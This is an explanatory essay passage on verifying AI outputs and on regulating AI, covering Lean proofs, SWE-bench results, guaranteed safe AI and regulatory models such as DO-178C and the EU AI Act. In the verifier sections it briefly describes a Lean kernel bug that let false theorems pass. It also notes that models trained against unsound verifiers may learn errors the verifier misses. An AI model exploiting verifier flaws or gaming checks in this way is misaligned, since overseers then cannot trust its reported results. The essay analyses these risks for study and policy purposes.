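The two companies' proofs differ considerably in size. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) puts Anthropic's Lean code at roughly 73,000 lines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, puts OpenAI's at about 440,000. OpenAI's lower bound is also slightly weaker. Lean does not rank one proof above the other, just as the H.264 format does not rank a small bitstream above a large one.

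### What a person still has to confirm

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the one people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

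Lean would accept that statement as grammatical but could not accept a proof of it. A more dangerous mistake produces a statement that is true but too easy to prove. In VP ≠ VNP, a calculation may reuse intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition had left out reuse, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of calculation, and a correct proof of it would leave Valiant's question open. A reader therefore has to check the definitions of the permanent, the permitted calculations and their size, but doesn't have to read the proof.

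This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it can still be a lot of work. For an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, the essential definitions run to about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

Readers also have to check which result the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. In another case, the refutation of a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A standard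 that accepted the label "checked in Lean" would need to require that the exact statement checked appear next to it.

The kernel can also have faults. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. It came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to the postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A second, independently written checker did not have the same bug, which is a good reason to run both. Such bugs matter more when the proofs come from an AI system that tries a huge number of approaches, since it may find a flaw that no honest mathematician would run into.

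Soundness doesn't make a proof readable either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of OpenAI's October papers "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", even though the paper has a Lean certificate. This hardly matters to a user who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to learn from the proof need it to be readable, which Lean can't check.

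Checking an output can also take a lot of computing power, even when it is much easier than finding one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described 13 million lines of Lean that Claude had written in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking them, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Machine checking still compares well with human checking, which took months for the original 129-page proof.

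### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so developers rely on automated tests, which are a weaker check. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A program that passes can still be wrong on every other input, or be correct but hard to maintain.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding agents, uses tests like these. It gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the agent's solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked the results against human judgement. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. They could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was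 of poor quality.

Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divides each AI score by 68 percent, so a model whose changes maintainers approve 34 percent of the time scores 50. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after comments, which human developers normally do, so current agents in normal use may do considerably better. But the finding is strong evidence that passing the tests doesn't mean the work is finished.

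Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a project's history can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one change and not every valid solution. A test might require the original author's exact wording for an error message. A standard with tests like that would prescribe the method by accident.

An unsound verifier is most dangerous on hard tasks. Let *q* be the share of a system's outputs that are right, and suppose the verifier accepts all of these and also a share *a* of the wrong ones. Then

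share of accepted outputs that are wrong = (1 − *q*)*a* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*]

The table uses a verifier that wrongly accepts only 1 percent of wrong outputs.

| Outputs that are right | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 percent |

A developer can let a weak system keep trying until an output passes, as long as the verifier is sound. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong outputs and the task is hard, most of the outputs that pass will be wrong. Training a model to pass the verifier can make this worse, because the model may learn to make errors that the verifier misses.

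A formal proof covers the inputs that a verifier hasn't tested, and AI systems have started writing programs with such proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for this purpose), 44 percent in a version of Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Current models could probably do much better, given how much Lean mathematics AI systems have produced in 2026.

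The specification then becomes the weak point. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts customers, and the specification requires the output to be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same customers as the input. Sorting is simple enough for an engineer to notice the omission, but a specification for a hospital's booking system could be hundreds of pages long and still leave out a requirement that nobody thought of.

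### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about programs and theorems concern things fully defined on paper. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending such proofs to what AI systems do in the world. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The same parts can also check one proposed action at a time.

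Take an AI system that controls an insulin pump, with simplified figures. The specification requires the patient's blood sugar to stay at or above 4 units. According to the world model, each dose unit of insulin lowers it by between 1.5 and 3. The patient is now at 9, so a dose *u* is safe if

9 − 3*u* ≥ 4, or *u* ≤ 1.67

The verifier accepts a proposed dose of 1.5 because, under the model, the patient can't fall below 4.5. It rejects a dose of 2, which could take the patient to 3. The AI system may arrive at its proposal in any way.

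Suppose the patient has just run a long race, and each dose unit now lowers blood sugar by 4. The accepted dose of 1.5 brings it down to 3. The proof is valid, but it relied on a model that was wrong for the patient after the race.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that nobody has an adequate formal model of the world or of harm. An insulin pump is an easy case because doctors have measured how insulin works and broadly agree on what counts as dangerously low blood sugar. A general-purpose assistant might send a message to a stranger, and no equation predicts what the stranger will do next. Defining manipulation or unfair treatment precisely enough for a proof is just as hard. There is also no textbook definition of harm to check a formal one against, whereas a mathematician who suspects an error in a Lean definition can compare it with a textbook.

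Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact or complete. It can use ranges wide enough to include the truth, and the specification can rule out a few disastrous outcomes without defining everything people value. Engineers already build aircraft and power stations using imperfect models with safety margins. AI systems could also help write the models, which people would then review.

The reply is convincing for machines with well-understood physics, but wide ranges can rule out useful outputs. If the pump's model allowed for each dose unit lowering blood sugar by up to 6, the runner would be safe, but the largest permitted dose would fall from 1.67 to 0.83. If it allowed for up to 10, the limit would be 0.5, leaving many patients with harmfully high blood sugar. A wider range makes the verifier more likely to be sound in the real world but less complete. For an assistant with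 internet access, a range wide enough to cover every possible reaction would probably rule out almost everything useful.

Rejection also has to be safe. A school can discard a bad timetable and wait for another, and a pump can usually delay a dose by a few minutes. A self-driving car at full speed can't do nothing if the verifier rejects its next manoeuvre. It needs a fallback, such as braking in its lane, and before accepting each new action the verifier has to check that the fallback will still be available afterwards.

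### Which tasks have a sound verifier

A task has a sound verifier if people can define a right answer precisely and check it with information they have at the time. Many tasks only partly meet this condition.

| Task | What a sound verifier can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factorising a number | The factors are right | Nothing |
| Proving a theorem | The formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement |
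| Making a school timetable | There are no clashes or missing lessons | Whether it is convenient |
| Writing code with a proof | The code meets its specification | Whether the specification is complete |
| Choosing an insulin dose | The dose is safe under the model | Whether the model fits the patient today |
| Writing a legal opinion | The cited cases exist | Whether the argument is right |
| Forecasting an election | The probabilities add up to 100 percent | Whether the forecast is any good |

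The last two have no sound verifier for what the customer is paying for. People can score forecasts after the election, but that is too late to stop anyone from using a bad one. Most of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice, explanations and letters, also lacks a sound verifier.

Customers can sometimes make an answer easier to check by asking for a different output. If a tenant asks an AI system whether a lease allows them to leave early, no program can verify a plain "yes". If the tenant asks for the relevant clause word for word, a program can confirm that the clause is in the lease, and a lawyer can read one paragraph instead of forty pages. The lawyer still has to decide what the clause means and whether another clause overrides it.

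## Why rules also cover methods and management

For tasks with no sound verifier, a regulator who looked only at test results would miss some failures and find others too late. Regulators of food, buildings and aircraft had this problem long before AI, and many of them also regulate how companies build their products and manage their work.

### When a regulator can rely on results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work they affect. A performance rule might limit the amount of a chemical in a factory's smoke. A method rule, which they call technology-based, might specify which filter the factory must install. A management rule requires the company to identify its own risks and plan how to control them. Method and management rules are both process standards, but a management rule still lets the factory choose its filter.

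Performance rules work where the government can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, at low cost. Method rules work where companies are much alike and their technology changes slowly, so that one method suits them all. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for a management rule. In the American meat industry, one of their examples, inspectors used to look at and smell each carcass, which doesn't detect bacteria, and plants differ too much for a single set of instructions. Rules issued in 1996 require each plant to identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each one, and record what it does when it exceeds a limit.

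Regulators also need the measurement in time to act on it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop with officials from a dozen US agencies. A monitor in a chimney measures pollution continuously, but regulators cannot wait for a meltdown to learn whether a nuclear plant is safe. Someone has to predict the risk with a model, and a company may interpret its own model too favourably, which one participant called "legitimate self-delusion". Regulators can also track warning signs, such as how often a plant shuts down each year, but these are useful only if they appear early enough for someone to prevent an accident.

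How tightly a performance rule is worded also matters. In the workshop's example, a loose rule requires a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule requires the plants to stay at least three feet from the track. The tight rule is easy to check with a tape measure, but three feet may be too little in a dry summer. The loose rule addresses the real danger, but the inspector and the railway may disagree about whether a particular bush breaks it.

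A tight rule can also measure the wrong thing. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese describes an early US rule that required medicine bottles to resist children. Manufacturers complied, but many adults also struggled to open the bottles, so they left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually required bottles that adults could open and children couldn't. Similarly, the first air bag test used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it put children and smaller adults at additional risk. In both cases, the companies met an incomplete rule rather than cheating as Volkswagen did.

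This doesn't prove that process rules work better. Coglianese writes in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the case for performance rules is still largely theoretical, because researchers have produced little evidence on how they work in practice. Much of the argument therefore depends on individual cases.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure of a performance-based code began on 1 January 1993, when New Zealand replaced building rules that prescribed materials and methods. Builders could now use an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents indicated that it would meet the new code. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency, and the change had been in preparation for years. The same reform let private certifiers compete with local councils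 to approve buildings.

Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. They had no eaves, and their walls were a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame. Many had no gap behind the skin for water to drain away, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with strong wind. Water got in through cracks and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames.

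In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 homes were affected, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. They estimated the cost of repairs, including legal and other expenses, at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. According to the NZ Herald, Peter Dyer's 2019 book *Rottenomics* gives much higher figures of at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion.

Layton points out that the cost of repairs is not the net cost of changing the code. Converting the NZ$11.3 billion from 2008 to 1991 prices halves it to NZ$5.6 billion. A full calculation would also subtract the cost of leaks that would have happened under the old rules and any savings from cheaper building. Layton thinks it just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm. That seems unlikely if Dyer's figures are roughly right, but Layton's point about net cost holds.

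*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) draws on two official inquiries to explain what went wrong. The code had no objective for providing shelter and gave too little detail about keeping out moisture. It had no approved methods for making a building weathertight, and the system for certifying products such as wall cladding was inadequate. The law did not require inspections during construction. Many private certifiers were poorly trained, and the national authority had not vetted them properly. Developers could build where the council was lenient or hire a private certifier, which led to a "race to the bottom".

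*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that many people regard the affair as a model of how not to regulate by performance. May puts more of the blame on how New Zealand ran the system. Similar walls failed in Vancouver and in parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. But Vancouver stopped their use until Canada had updated its code, while in New Zealand the problem grew for years. Both official inquiries supported keeping the performance-based approach.

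May's explanation is convincing and fits the conditions that Coglianese and colleagues describe. The code didn't define the result well enough, few people could judge a new kind of wall in advance, and the evidence came late. By the time an owner found the rot, the builder might have gone out of business. Councils then often had to pay the other parties' shares of the damages as well as their own.

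New Zealand's later reform left builders free to use new methods but put more controls on the people who approve them. Under the Building Act 2004, a council that approves buildings needs accreditation, which covers its technical competence, equipment and procedures. Private organisations may apply too, but none had been accredited when Layton was writing, around 2011. A 2009 review found that designers tended to think meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where one company trains the model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product.

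### How regulators approve aircraft software

Aviation authorities rely on process evidence for software because they can't measure the result they want. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the usual target for catastrophic failures comes from. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, a total of about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures each, there are 100 ways to lose it. For the whole fleet to expect no more than about one such failure in its lifetime, each kind can occur at most

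1 / (10^7 × 100) = 10^−9 times per hour

Butler and Finelli calculated that testing for a rate this low would take far too long. The industry instead uses the DO-178C guidelines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as a way to get software approved, and in *AC 20-115D* it tells applicants to satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce the associated records.

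The level depends on how much harm a failure could do, with level A for failures that could be catastrophic. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. Rushby describes the previous edition, DO-178B, which had slightly fewer objectives at the top levels but worked similarly. Developers have to plan their work, write down requirements, trace each requirement to code and tests, and have people outside the development team do some of the checking. They can still choose their own design and tools.

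One level A objective, modified condition/decision coverage, has no counterpart in H.264 conformance testing. It requires the tester to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic mode is on. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

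| Wheels on ground | Lever pulled | Automatic mode | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | No | Off |
| Yes | No | No | Off |
| Yes | No | Yes | On |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in the lever, and the last two only in the automatic mode. Engineers have to derive these tests from the written requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. If the code contains a branch that no requirement mentions, the tests won't reach it, and the measurement will show that it was missed. A test of outputs alone could easily miss such a branch.

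It is less obvious how more objectives make a failure rarer, since they concern whether the software is correct and not how often it fails. Rushby discusses an answer from earlier researchers, which is that the evidence supports a claim that the software has no faults at all:

chance of failure per hour = chance that the software is faulty × failure rate if it is faulty

If engineers are 99.9 percent sure that the software is free of faults, and faulty software would fail once in a million hours, the probability of failure per hour is 10^−3 × 10^−6 = 10^−9. The 99.9 percent is a judgement based on the quality of the work, and no test can confirm it directly.

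Rushby wrote around 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. The software broadly did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous, and the safety assessment behind it had underestimated the risk. DO-178C gives good evidence that software matches its requirements, but it doesn't show that the requirements are right.

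Rushby also suggests that the guidelines work partly because of the industry that uses them. A few experienced companies build passenger aircraft, the aircraft resemble one another, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. Investigators study every accident, and their findings inform later rules. DO-178C came 20 years after DO-178B, whereas AI companies can replace a model several times within a year. AI products also vary widely, from film recommendations to medical advice.

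The coverage objective also suits neural networks poorly, because a network's behaviour comes from its weights. A handful of tests could meet the objective without revealing much about how the network behaves. AI regulators can copy the principle of asking for evidence about development, but would need different evidence.

### What the EU AI Act fixes

The European Union's AI Act combines all three kinds of rule. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement or medical devices.

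Article 15 is a performance rule that requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider has to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. But the article gives no numbers, so it resembles the loose version of the railway rule.

Article 10 regulates a method. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, with statistical properties suited to the people the system is meant for. The provider must also look for possible biases. A hiring tool could therefore break Article 10 even if it did well on every test. This is a reasonable precaution where a test might not include the applicants whom the tool treats badly. The article leaves some freedom, because only the rules on test data apply to systems that are not trained on data.

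Article 17 covers management, requiring providers to have written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Act also requires them to manage risks in a "continuous iterative process". *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites this phrase as evidence that the Act depends heavily on management rules.

The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request, and once one is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. The bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due in 2026 and 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need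 outside assessment, such as medical devices.

*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) reports that the standard for Article 17, EN 18286, was still unpublished and uncited on 21 July 2026. Other drafts in the series cover risk management, data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness. The accuracy and robustness draft, prEN 18229-2, matters most for a comparison with H.264 because it could lead two testers to check Article 15 in the same way.

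Until then, providers must decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* warns that their internal documents may become the standard courts later judge them by. It gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced it to stop.

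Regulators can turn a vague duty into a measurable one. US law has long banned hiring tests that unjustifiably exclude people by race or sex, without defining how large a disparity has to be. In 1978, federal agencies issued guidelines with a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's is generally evidence of a problem. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, so the employer would normally have to justify the test. The rule has weaknesses, especially with small groups, but a regulator can apply it without relying on the employer's own definition of a large disparity.

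### Management standards, voluntary tests and legal protection

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that is related to EN 18286 and better known. Naderi and colleagues, who work for the certification company BSI, explain that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation, while EN 18286 concerns a defined set of AI systems. Suppose a company sells one tool for hiring and another for marking exams. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would examine how the company manages its AI work in general. Under EN 18286, the auditor would also need records showing that each tool had passed its design checks and that somebody was monitoring it after sale.

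Naderi and colleagues see a large overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 in matters such as leadership, planning and staff training. But they say the standard has no equivalent for some of Article 17's duties, such as reporting serious incidents. BSI sells certification, so it benefits when companies want both, but the difference is real. Neither certificate establishes that a tool is accurate. If a company carefully recorded that its exam-marking tool agrees with teachers only 70 percent of the time, the auditor would have to consider whether the company had a sensible process for deciding that this was good enough.

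The United States has relied more on voluntary testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute within NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Its staff can look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and report what they find to the developer. The agreements don't prescribe a training method, set a pass mark or let CAISI block a release, so they are more a source of information than a standard.

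Some US states encourage companies to follow management standards by offering them legal protection. Colorado's AI law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise followed ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable one. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 includes a similar defence. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have gone further by letting the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and giving certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

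These laws give companies a reason to adopt voluntary standards, but the reward depends mainly on how they manage risk. Someone harmed by a product from a company that manages risk well could find it harder to win a case than someone harmed by an equally bad product from a careless company.

| Requirement | What it fixes | How someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Output, but with no numerical limit | The provider tests the system and states its accuracy; an outside assessor may repeat tests for some products |
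| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Method: the choice and handling of data | The provider documents the data; an outside assessor may examine them for some products |
| EU AI Act, Article 17, with draft EN 18286 | Management, with evidence for each system | The provider or an auditor reviews procedures and records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of the organisation | A certifier audits companies that ask for a certificate |
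| CAISI agreements | Nothing binding | Government staff test models before and after release |
| Colorado (2024) and Texas defences | Mostly management | The company presents its evidence once the state alleges a violation |

Only Article 15 and the CAISI agreements deal mainly with what a system does, and neither sets a common pass mark. China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets one but adds detailed rules on training data. None of these rules leaves the method open as H.264 does for encoders and decoders.

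### Licensed private regulators

Some scholars want governments to move closer to regulating results. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would cover. They propose that governments set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Governments would license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to achieve these outcomes. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

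A private regulator for banks might build software that regularly samples transactions and checks how the bank's AI handled them. Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector would build tools like this, but they expect competition to attract funding for them. The same private regulator could also work in many countries under separate licences.

New Zealand's private certifiers are a warning. If AI companies choose their own regulator, they may choose the most lenient one, and a regulator that needs customers has a reason to be lenient. To address this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit each regulator against the required outcomes and set rules to protect the integrity of the market. New Zealand didn't do this properly, so its experience doesn't rule out private regulators.

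But this answer has the same measurement problem. A government can compare regulators by counting fraudulent payments, but if nobody can count how often chatbots give harmful medical advice, it can't easily tell a good regulator from a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every case. It looks most promising for narrow uses with results that people can count.

### Private consensus standards

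*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for a larger role for voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civil society write together. It cites the internet, mobile networks and encryption, where such standards have worked for decades. The people who write them know the technology and can revise them faster than a legislature can change a law. The standards can also apply across borders, and companies can try competing standards and keep the better ones.

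Mueller and Yoo accept that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard and that industry may dominate the committees. Just Security adds that industry members have a reason to keep requirements loose. Mueller and Yoo reply that critics should compare private standards with actual regulation, not with a perfect system that nobody can build. They think better committee rules and government support can reduce both problems.

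Comparing real institutions is fair, and the EU's missed deadline partly supports their view of regulation. It also counts against them a little, since standards bodies missed it. Their precedents are also weaker than they look. A phone that ignores the mobile network's standard can't make calls, but the need for compatibility doesn't push companies towards safe answers. Private standards for AI safety would therefore need other support, perhaps from laws like the one in Texas.

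### Continuous assessment in real use

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks regulators pay too much attention to tests before release. *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) argues that nobody can foresee every task, tool and setting in which a general-purpose system will operate. A test can't cover a tool invented a year later. Stoica would keep some testing as a baseline but concentrate on independent, continuous assessment of what systems do in use. Duties would grow with a system's autonomy and reach, and companies that monitored their systems in good faith and quickly disclosed and fixed problems would get some legal protection. Stoica is also executive chairman of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models and could benefit from the proposal.

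The argument about new tools is strong and matches the limits of testing in other fields, but monitoring finds many harms only after they have happened. This is acceptable for a clumsy translation, which the company can correct, but not for an attack that kills thousands of people. The comparison with humans also has a weakness, because police can arrest a person who commits a crime, while a faulty model may make the same mistake in millions of conversations before anyone notices.

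Stoica's baseline of earlier tests partly addresses this objection. But for the most serious risks, the baseline would have to be demanding, which would make the proposal more like existing plans for testing before release.

### Rules that require good management

Coglianese and Crum think management rules will stay useful longer than specific tests. AI products have so many uses, and change so fast, that a regulator can't write one test for all of them. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which works only if the road stays where it is, and a management rule to a leash, which allows movement but needs someone to hold it. Under a management rule, a company would have to identify possible harms, plan against them, test, monitor, and update the plan. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow uses, such as an AI system that brakes a car, and specific rules for well-understood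 risks, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks about self-harm.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona on a dark night in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more testing at night. But a reviewer could also have missed the need for it.

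The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that link management rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer illnesses from food. But May describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002. Inspectors failed to act, and the company eventually recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

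Critics often say that management rules reward paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer's model of a company's incentives shows when this will happen. Let *C* be the cost of writing a plan and *M* the company's gain from carrying it out, which is negative if doing so costs more than it saves. Let *P*₁ be the expected penalty for having no plan, and *P*₂ the expected penalty for having one and ignoring it. The table uses invented figures, with *C* = $20,000, *M* = −$400,000, *P*₁ = $200,000 and *P*₂ = $80,000.

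| Company's choice | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write no plan | −*P*₁ | −$200,000 |
| Write a plan and ignore it | −*C* − *P*₂ | −$100,000 |
| Write a plan and carry it out | *M* − *C* | −$420,000 |

The company's cheapest choice is to write a plan and not follow it. Raising *P*₂ above $400,000 would make ignoring the plan more expensive than carrying it out, but the company would then prefer to write no plan, unless *P*₁ also rose above $420,000. Both penalties depend on the chance of being caught, so a regulator must be able to check whether companies follow their plans. A Massachusetts law requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. It relies on companies discovering that some changes save money, which makes *M* positive.

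Checking some results as well makes it harder for a company to pass on documents alone. Under American meat rules, government laboratories test samples for salmonella, so a plant with an excellent plan can still fail if its meat is contaminated. An AI regulator could similarly test a system on cases the company has not seen, or compare the company's incident records with user complaints.

Process rules can also lock in particular methods. A rule that requires people to label training data, for instance, would become a burden if developers found a better way to train. Rushby's account of aircraft software suggests a remedy that is difficult to apply. DO-178B lets a company propose another method if it meets the "intent" of an objective, but the guidelines mostly don't state that intent. The coverage objective described above makes engineers test the code thoroughly, write detailed requirements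 and find code that the requirements don't explain. A new method that only tested the code thoroughly might be approved without providing the other two benefits.

Rushby therefore recommends publishing the reason for each objective. Coglianese and colleagues describe a related approach, the equivalency clause, which lets a company depart from a prescribed method if it can demonstrate comparable performance. For AI, such a clause would help most where testers can measure that performance. If they can't, a company may be unable to prove that its method is better, and the regulator must either accept the company's judgement or keep requiring the old method.
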